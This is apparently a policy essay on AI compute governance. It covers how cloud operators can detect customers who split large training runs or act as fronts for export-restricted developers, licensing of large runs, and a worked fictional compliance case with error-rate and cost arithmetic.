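Renting out chips doesn't by itself qualify cloud operators to use section 314(b), which covers financial institutions and their associations. Egan and Heim recommended that compute providers cooperate with one another and with government to limit evasion. For cooperation to work in the case of Fenwick's four contracts, the operators would need a way to recognise that their records concern the same people.

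Company names and legal entity identifiers won't reveal the link if Fenwick uses four different companies. Operators should also compare beneficial owners, payers, the office networks from which administrators log in, and the addresses that receive model updates. In Fenwick's case, the shared update address may be the best clue because the four copies of the model have to exchange information, though a relay at each site could disguise it.

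Replacing passport numbers with ordinary hashes would not protect the owners' privacy very well, because a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values and a computer can quickly hash them all and look for matches. A safer design would use a secret key held by a central body, or private set intersection, a method that lets two parties find the entries they share without revealing the rest.

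Legal protection would have to cover honest mistakes as well as correct suspicions. Otherwise, an operator that names an innocent developer could face a claim for breach of confidence. Operators in Europe would also need a lawful ground for sharing personal data. Customers need some protection too, because if one operator's vague suspicion leads three others to cancel their contracts, a legitimate laboratory could lose all its computing power without learning why. A sensible rule would require each operator to make its own decision and would give a central body the power to correct false entries.

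Competition law also limits what cloud companies can share with each other. They compete for the same customers, so a list showing who rents how many chips, at what price and until when would help them raise prices or take each other's business. Egan and Heim asked the US government to publish guidance on what providers may share under antitrust law. In a useful precedent from cybersecurity, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. For compute, operators could send identifiers and chip-hours to a central body and receive only a warning when combined use passes a threshold.

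A central body also deals better with a dishonest operator. If Linden belonged to an information-sharing network like the one under section 314(b), the other operators might tell it that they suspected Fenwick, and Linden could pass those suspicions on to Fenwick. This risk is lower for banks because section 314(b) covers institutions with anti-money-laundering duties and federal supervision. Most compute operators have no comparable supervisor.

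### Licences for large training runs

Several researchers have proposed international controls on large runs. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager and colleagues, 2023) would have an international organisation certify countries and leave each country to regulate its own developers. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2024) would license both developers and large data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would go much further, banning training above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring clusters of more than 16 H100s or their equivalent.

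Any of these systems would need to connect permission for a run with the company that rents the chips. For Alder's original contract, a licence could work as follows:

1. Fenwick applies for the licence, which names Fenwick, its ultimate parent, the maximum number of operations, and every company that may rent chips or do the engineering for the run. Alder and Elm would both be on it.
2. Before giving Alder access, the operator finds the licence in a central register and compares Alder's registration number and owners with the entry. It also asks Fenwick to confirm the contract, using contact details from the register, in case Alder has copied someone else's licence number.
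3. Each operator regularly reports the chips and chip-hours used under the licence. The register converts them into estimated operations and adds them up.
4. The register warns every operator on the licence before the run reaches its maximum. If Fenwick's parent changes, the licensing body reviews the licence before the work continues.

A developer that never applies for a licence is harder to catch. Suppose the law requires a licence above 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and operators must report any customer that passes 10²⁴, licensed or not. In the four-way split, each site performs only about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, so no operator would see a run large enough to need a licence. All four would still report their customers on about day 49. If the register linked those customers to a common developer, their combined total would pass the licence limit on day 61, with a month of the run left.

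The difficult step is recognising that the customers share a developer. Ownership data would connect all four immediately if they had the same parent. But if Fenwick used four unrelated companies like Alder, their owners would have nothing in common, and the customers could be linked only through payments, logins and traffic. A lower reporting threshold would give earlier warnings, but it would also bring in many more innocent customers to compare.

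### Checking whether states enforce the rules

An international register is only as reliable as the countries that supply its data. FATF checks its members through mutual evaluations. Experts from other countries examine a country's laws, visit for about two weeks to interview officials and private firms, and draft a report that FATF's members discuss before adopting it. The experts grade the laws against 40 recommendations and separately grade 11 outcomes to judge how well the system works.

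A compute regime could copy that separation. A country might have an excellent law on checking compute customers but never inspect a data centre. Evaluators should therefore ask how many operators the national inspector visited, how it chose them and what happened to those that failed. They would also need to repeat a few of the inspector's checks on randomly chosen servers.

Peer evaluation is too slow to replace inspections during a run. FATF's current cycle is meant to take six years, while Alder's run takes ten weeks. Peer evaluation can also become political. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, but Ukraine's requests that year to put Russia on the blacklist failed.

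FATF nonetheless has some influence over countries that perform badly. It puts those that agree to fix serious weaknesses on a "grey list", and asks its members to take stronger measures against the few on its blacklist. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. FATF grey-listed the United Arab Emirates, now a major location for AI data centres, in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024 after it strengthened its controls.

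### When a state refuses inspection

Since October 2022, American export policy has had a procedure for governments that prevent inspections. Once a government has blocked a check on a company for 60 days, BIS can begin putting the company on its Unverified List. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving it to the Entity List. In December 2022, BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List after China allowed the checks. This is some evidence that the threat works, at least when the government wants the companies to keep buying American goods.

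The November rule also puts pressure on governments. The Bureau of Industry and Security plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and says the consequences could include import restrictions, new chip licence requirements and a lower status under US export controls. Trager and colleagues similarly propose letting states restrict uncertified countries' access to AI chips and refuse imports of goods made with those countries' AI.

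An operator that can't verify a customer because the customer's government forbids inspection should treat the developer's identity and parent as unknown and refuse a run that needs a licence. The company may be willing to cooperate but legally unable to. China's 2021 data security law, for example, bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement bodies without government approval. A joint inspection by the country's own authorities and foreign experts might satisfy both sides if the foreign experts chose which files to open.

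Refusing service works poorly against a country that can train models on its own chips. China can direct its developers to data centres that use Huawei processors, where foreign suppliers have no influence over the operator. An international licence would then depend on China agreeing to inspections for its own reasons, such as wanting to inspect American laboratories in return.

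## Working a case from application to decision

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a Singapore company named Marlow, founded eight months earlier, asks an operator in Malaysia for 4,000 H100s. It wants them for 100 days from 11 January 2027, just after the suspension of BIS's Affiliates Rule is due to end. The operator already has the chips. At 40 percent utilisation, the run would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations:

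4,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At $5 per chip-hour, it would cost $48 million. Marlow and everyone it deals with are imaginary.

### From the application to escalation

An analyst in the operator's compliance team works through the file.

| What the file contains | What the analyst asks | What she learns | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order for 4,000 H100s, about 63 million TPP | Could this customer alone take the operator over the 12 million limit? | Yes, if the computing is for a restricted company | Proceed to a full check |
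| Two owners, Neave (60%) and Oakes (40%), both living in Singapore | Is either on a restricted list, and is there a parent company? | No to both | Proceed |
| A registry extract that matches the declaration and shows paid-up capital of S$100,000 | Where will $48 million come from? | Marlow says that "partners" are funding the run | Ask for names |
| A $9.6 million deposit from Pembury, a trading company in Dubai | What does Pembury get for its money? | Marlow calls it a strategic partner and sends no agreement | Ask for the agreement |
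| Three employees, but a request for 14 administrator accounts | Who employs the other 11 people? | Marlow says they are contractors and their employer is confidential | Ask again |
| A network order for weekly copies of the weights to Quince, another Singapore company | Who owns Quince, and will it use the model? | Marlow says Quince only stores files | Escalate |

The analyst finishes the ownership and registry checks in an afternoon and finds nothing wrong. The most useful detail in the registry extract is the paid-up capital, which the analyst wasn't looking for. Two founders with S$100,000 in their company can't pay for this run, so somebody else probably wants the result enough to fund it.

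BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) is written for companies that ship chips, but much of it suits a file like Marlow's. It advises them to consider whether a customer was incorporated after October 2022, when the US first restricted these chips. Marlow was, which counts against it, but so were most AI start-ups, so the analyst notes the date and moves on. The guidance also lists warning signs, including almost no online presence and incomplete information about a company's headquarters or parent. When the customer is not the end user, it recommends getting the end user's name, address and headquarters, none of which the analyst has.

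She could send Marlow another form, but a signed statement that Pembury is a partner would add little. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), the regulator's review of more than 150 British financial firms, criticised firms that used sanctions questionnaires only to have customers vouch for themselves.

The file therefore goes to the head of compliance, who has the authority to refuse a customer and earns no commission. She asks Marlow for four documents within ten working days: its agreement with Pembury, the engineers' contract, the order for the model, and a chart of Quince's owners. Meanwhile, the sales team may offer the chips to other customers.

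### When the model is for a restricted company

Marlow sends two of the four documents. The agreement with Pembury shows that it is paying on behalf of a principal whose name is blacked out. The engineers' contract is with Quince, so the company that supposedly only stores files also employs the people who will train the model. Marlow sends neither the order nor the chart, but the head of compliance can find Quince's parent without Marlow's help. A Singapore company with a corporate shareholder generally has to file accounts, which anyone can buy. Quince's accounts list Rowan, a laboratory in Shenzhen, as its ultimate parent.

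Marlow still passes every ownership test. But Rowan's subsidiary is doing the training and will receive the weights, so the operator now has good reason to believe that the computing is for a restricted company. The operator can't give Marlow access without a BIS licence. The 90-day transition period covers only existing customers, and National Law Review notes that no licence exceptions apply unless BIS provides otherwise.

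The head of compliance offers to apply for a licence that names Rowan as the end user. If Marlow agreed, the chips would stay off until BIS issued the licence. Marlow replies by letter that Quince has left the project, the weights will stay in Malaysia and it would like to sign this week. The letter names no other source for the $48 million and no other engineers.

She refuses. BIS's guidance warns companies not to "self-blind", and American export rules prohibit going ahead with a transaction knowing that a violation is about to occur. Marlow has stopped mentioning Rowan, but the operator still knows about it. The operator screens Pembury again, returns the deposit to the account it came from, and records the engineers' names so that the analyst can find this file if the same 11 people turn up next month at a company with different owners.

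### When the explanation holds up

In a version of this case with one fact changed, Quince's accounts name its ultimate parent as Sorrel, a listed drug company in Osaka. Sorrel's annual report lists both Quince and Pembury as subsidiaries, and Pembury pays suppliers for the whole group. Marlow's founders used to run clusters at a cloud company and now run them for clients. Sorrel asked them to keep its name out of the application because the model concerns a drug Sorrel has not yet patented.

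Rowan could have told a similarly plausible story, so the head of compliance checks this one with people other than Marlow. She phones Sorrel's legal department on a number from its stock exchange filings. The department confirms the order, which gives Sorrel ownership of the weights, and sends her a copy of it. Quince supplies payroll records for the 11 engineers. The network address for the copies belongs to Sorrel's group.

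The operator proceeds, and its file names Sorrel as the real developer. The contract allows the weights to be sent only to the address she checked. Marlow must give notice before Sorrel licenses the model to a company in China, because BIS's explanation of the rule also covers customers that provide models to restricted companies.

The two files were identical until the accounts arrived. An operator that refused every customer with an outside payer and unnamed engineers would have turned Sorrel away.

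### How often a flag is wrong

The proportion of flagged customers that turn out like Sorrel depends on how rare fronts are. Suppose that 10 of an operator's 1,000 large customers are fronts for someone hidden. A check catches 80 percent of fronts and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else:

Fronts flagged = 10 × 0.80 = 8

Honest customers flagged = 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50

Only about one flagged customer in seven is a front, although the check is right about 95 percent of the time. If the operator puts the flagged customers through a second, independent check of equal quality, about 6 of the 8 fronts fail again, and so do 2 or 3 of the honest customers. The operator then misses nearly 4 fronts, 2 at the first check and 1 or 2 at the second.

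| Arrangement | Fronts flagged | Honest customers flagged | Fronts missed | Share of flagged customers that are fronts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 8 | 49.5 | 2 | 14% |
| Second independent check on those flagged | 6.4 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 72% |
| Second look at the same declaration | 8 | 49.5 | 2 | 14% |
| Two independent checks on everyone, with either enough to flag | 9.6 | 96.5 | 0.4 | 9% |

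The improvement in the second row depends on the two checks erring for different reasons. If the second analyst reads the same declaration and applies the same rules, she will flag the same 57 or 58 customers. A registry search often adds little, since the customer files its own entry.

Checks can also make the same mistakes when they use different sources. Suppose half of the false alarms are young companies with complicated funding, and both checks flag companies like these. About 25 honest customers would then fail both checks for that reason, along with about one of the others. Only a fifth of the customers who fail both would be fronts.

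The FCA describes an insurer that had a customer's written promises about its cargoes. When a claim raised doubts, the insurer checked those promises against a more independent source, data on where the ship had sailed. It could not resolve its concerns and reported the matter. The call to Sorrel and the network records provide a similar check on Marlow, because neither depends on what Marlow wrote. They aren't fully independent of each other, though, since a well-funded developer can prepare a false order and a false address together. A front skilled enough to pass one check is therefore more likely to pass the other, so the figure of 0.4 missed fronts is too low.

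The errors differ greatly in cost. Assume that every customer is Marlow's size and that a full review costs $20,000 in staff and legal time. Reviewing all 57 or 58 flagged customers costs about $1.15 million. Wrongly refusing one honest customer loses a $48 million sale, though the operator can probably rent some of the chips to someone else. Serving a front for a restricted company can bring a civil fine of up to $96 million, twice the value of the contract. The easiest cost to overlook is delay, which loses the operator $480,000 a day if it keeps 4,000 chips idle while it waits for documents. It should therefore finish its checks before the chips become free.

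### What banks spend and what they find

Nobody has published comparable error rates for compute operators, but banks offer some evidence. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 large American banks, which reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Banks that kept track said law enforcement had followed up on a median of 4 percent of the reports. For sanctions screening, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004 percent, or four in ten million.

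The institute lobbies for lighter rules, and its follow-up figure leaves out reports that investigators used without contacting the bank. But data from the British regulator, the FCA, support a similar conclusion. The FCA found that 95 percent of firms that reported screening had identified no true match among their customers since 2022. Some may have had no sanctioned customers, while others may have missed them. A-Team Insight reports that in the FCA's tests, systems identified the right sanctioned party in 90 percent of alerts when the name matched exactly and in 75 percent when it varied slightly.

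These detection rates look close to the 80 percent assumed above, but they measure an easier task, in which the sanctioned name was there for the software to find. A search on Neave and Oakes would find nothing even if the software were perfect, so 80 percent is probably too high for a check that relies mainly on ownership.

The banks' data on customers are more useful. Law enforcement followed up on 0.3 percent of the customers that the surveyed banks had classed as high-risk. This suggests trying a lower figure than 10 fronts per 1,000, although it isn't a count of criminals. With 3 fronts per 1,000, about 2 fronts and 2 or 3 honest companies would fail both independent checks. More than half of those customers would be honest, so failing both checks should lead to a demand for documents before a refusal.

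Banks' costs are less comparable. Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks* cites a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) that found due diligence cost an average of $15 per new account. That covers an identity check but not the work of reading a loan agreement. The $20,000 assumed for Marlow is more than a thousand times as much, but only 0.04 percent of the contract.

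GAO estimated that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American anti-money-laundering law, cost 11 banks between about $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. These costs ranged from 0.4 to 2.4 percent of operating expenses, and customer due diligence made up 29 percent of compliance costs on average, according to ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020). The burden tended to be proportionally greater for smaller banks, and a small GPU cloud with two compliance staff would probably feel it more than Amazon does.

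Manual review is slow at banks too. *US banks struggle with compliance screening delays, report finds* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes a survey in which eight in ten US financial institutions had delays in onboarding or payments at least occasionally, and almost a third had them often. LSEG Risk Intelligence, which ran the survey, sells screening services, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

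Companies can save money by dropping customers who are expensive to check. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2019) reports that 40 of 86 banks closed at least one money transmitter's account for money-laundering reasons between 2014 and 2016. Some customers hadn't supplied the information the banks needed, and others had become unprofitable because of compliance costs. A compute operator might likewise drop resellers and young companies. That would reduce its risk but also push honest start-ups towards operators that ask fewer questions.

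### After approval

In the second ending, the operator approved a particular run, so it needs to notice any changes. The baseline is 4,000 chips for 100 days, Pembury's payments, 14 named administrators and one destination for the weights. Software can compare most of this with the operator's records every day. It can also screen every name in the file daily, as 76 percent of the firms in the FCA's assessments did.

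| Change | Question to reopen | What the operator does meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A new payer | Who is funding the run now? | Accepts no money from the payer until it has an explanation |
| A new owner, lender or parent at Marlow, Quince or Sorrel | Do the ownership and headquarters tests still give the same result? | Blocks outgoing copies of the model |
| A name in the file appears on a restricted list | Is the customer blocked, or does it need a licence? | Pauses the job the same day |
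| A request for more chips or more time | Is this still the run that Marlow described? | Withholds the extra capacity |
| An unknown administrator or a new destination for large files | Who controls or receives the model? | Suspends the account or the transfer |
| The Affiliates Rule returns | Do listed parties own half of anyone in the transaction? | Redoes the calculation before the rule takes effect |

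Marlow's contract should require it to report changes of control at Quince and Sorrel as well as its own, because a change at either matters more than a change in Neave's stake.

The file should let a stranger reconstruct the decision. National Law Review recommends keeping ownership percentages and the reasoning behind screening decisions, and the FCA found files with poor audit trails and little to corroborate what customers had said. The operator should keep:

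- the customer's original answers, including ones it later corrected;
- dated copies of registry entries, accounts and list searches;
- notes of the call to Sorrel, with the source of the phone number;
- the TPP and ownership calculations;
- the name of whoever approved the run, the reasons, and any doubts that remained;
- the usage, payment and transfer records that the operator compared with the application.

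American export rules generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years, and OFAC has required ten since March 2025. The simplest approach is to keep the decision file for ten years. Login records contain more personal data, so the operator should keep only those relevant to the decision and delete the rest sooner.

### Stopping a run

Suppose that on day 40 a six-terabyte file starts moving from Marlow's cluster to an address outside Sorrel's group. It is about the size of a full checkpoint. The operator doesn't know whether this is theft, a new backup service or the first sign that the Sorrel papers were false. It should stop the transfer before it stops the training, because it can restart a paused job but can't recall a model that has left the building. The order of work would be:

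1. Block all large outgoing transfers from the cluster.
2. Save a checkpoint to storage that the operator controls, then pause the job. In a bare-metal rental, Marlow's engineers have to save it, so the operator gives them an hour before it disconnects the servers.
3. Suspend the administrator accounts and copy the logs before anyone can delete them.
4. Tell Marlow which contract term applies and what documents would settle the matter.
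5. Decide by a fixed date whether to resume, seek a licence or end the contract.

Someone with the authority to do this must be on duty at weekends. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes findings from a review of sanctions systems and controls* (2026) notes that British firms failed to freeze accounts before customers moved their assets. The FCA also describes a bank that returned a payment to a newly sanctioned customer because nobody screened the payment again. An operator could make the same mistake by refunding Pembury's remaining money after OFAC has listed Pembury.

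Speed matters more for a training run than for most bank accounts. In 2025, British financial firms took an average of 116 days to report a suspected sanctions breach after identifying it, while Marlow's whole run takes 100 days. If Marlow had been sending weekly copies to the wrong address, a stop on day 40 would leave the recipient with a model about 35 percent of the way through its planned training. The operator can prevent this by keeping all copies in its own data centres until the run ends, with backups in a second building. Sorrel may reasonably want to test the model earlier, and it can do so on the operator's machines.

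If the address turns out to belong to Rowan, the operator can't let the run continue for its remaining 60 days while it applies for a licence. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* refers to a prohibition on proceeding with a transaction while knowing that a violation has occurred. It is less clear whether the operator can hand over the saved checkpoint. The November rule repealed a separate export control on model weights, as National Law Review notes, but handing over the checkpoint would arguably complete the service that needed a licence. The operator should keep the checkpoint sealed until it has legal advice, and should also ask about disclosing the matter to BIS.

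If Marlow shows that Sorrel had only changed its backup provider, the operator should resume the run the same day. With hourly checkpoints, the stop itself wastes at most $20,000 of computing, but each day of waiting costs $480,000. The contract should settle in advance who pays. A fair term would let the operator pause a run on reasonable suspicion, require it to decide within perhaps ten days, and give an innocent customer the lost time back. Since August 2024, banks have had a formal process for asking OFAC to release funds they blocked in error (American Bankers Association, 2024). A compute customer has no such procedure unless its contract provides one.
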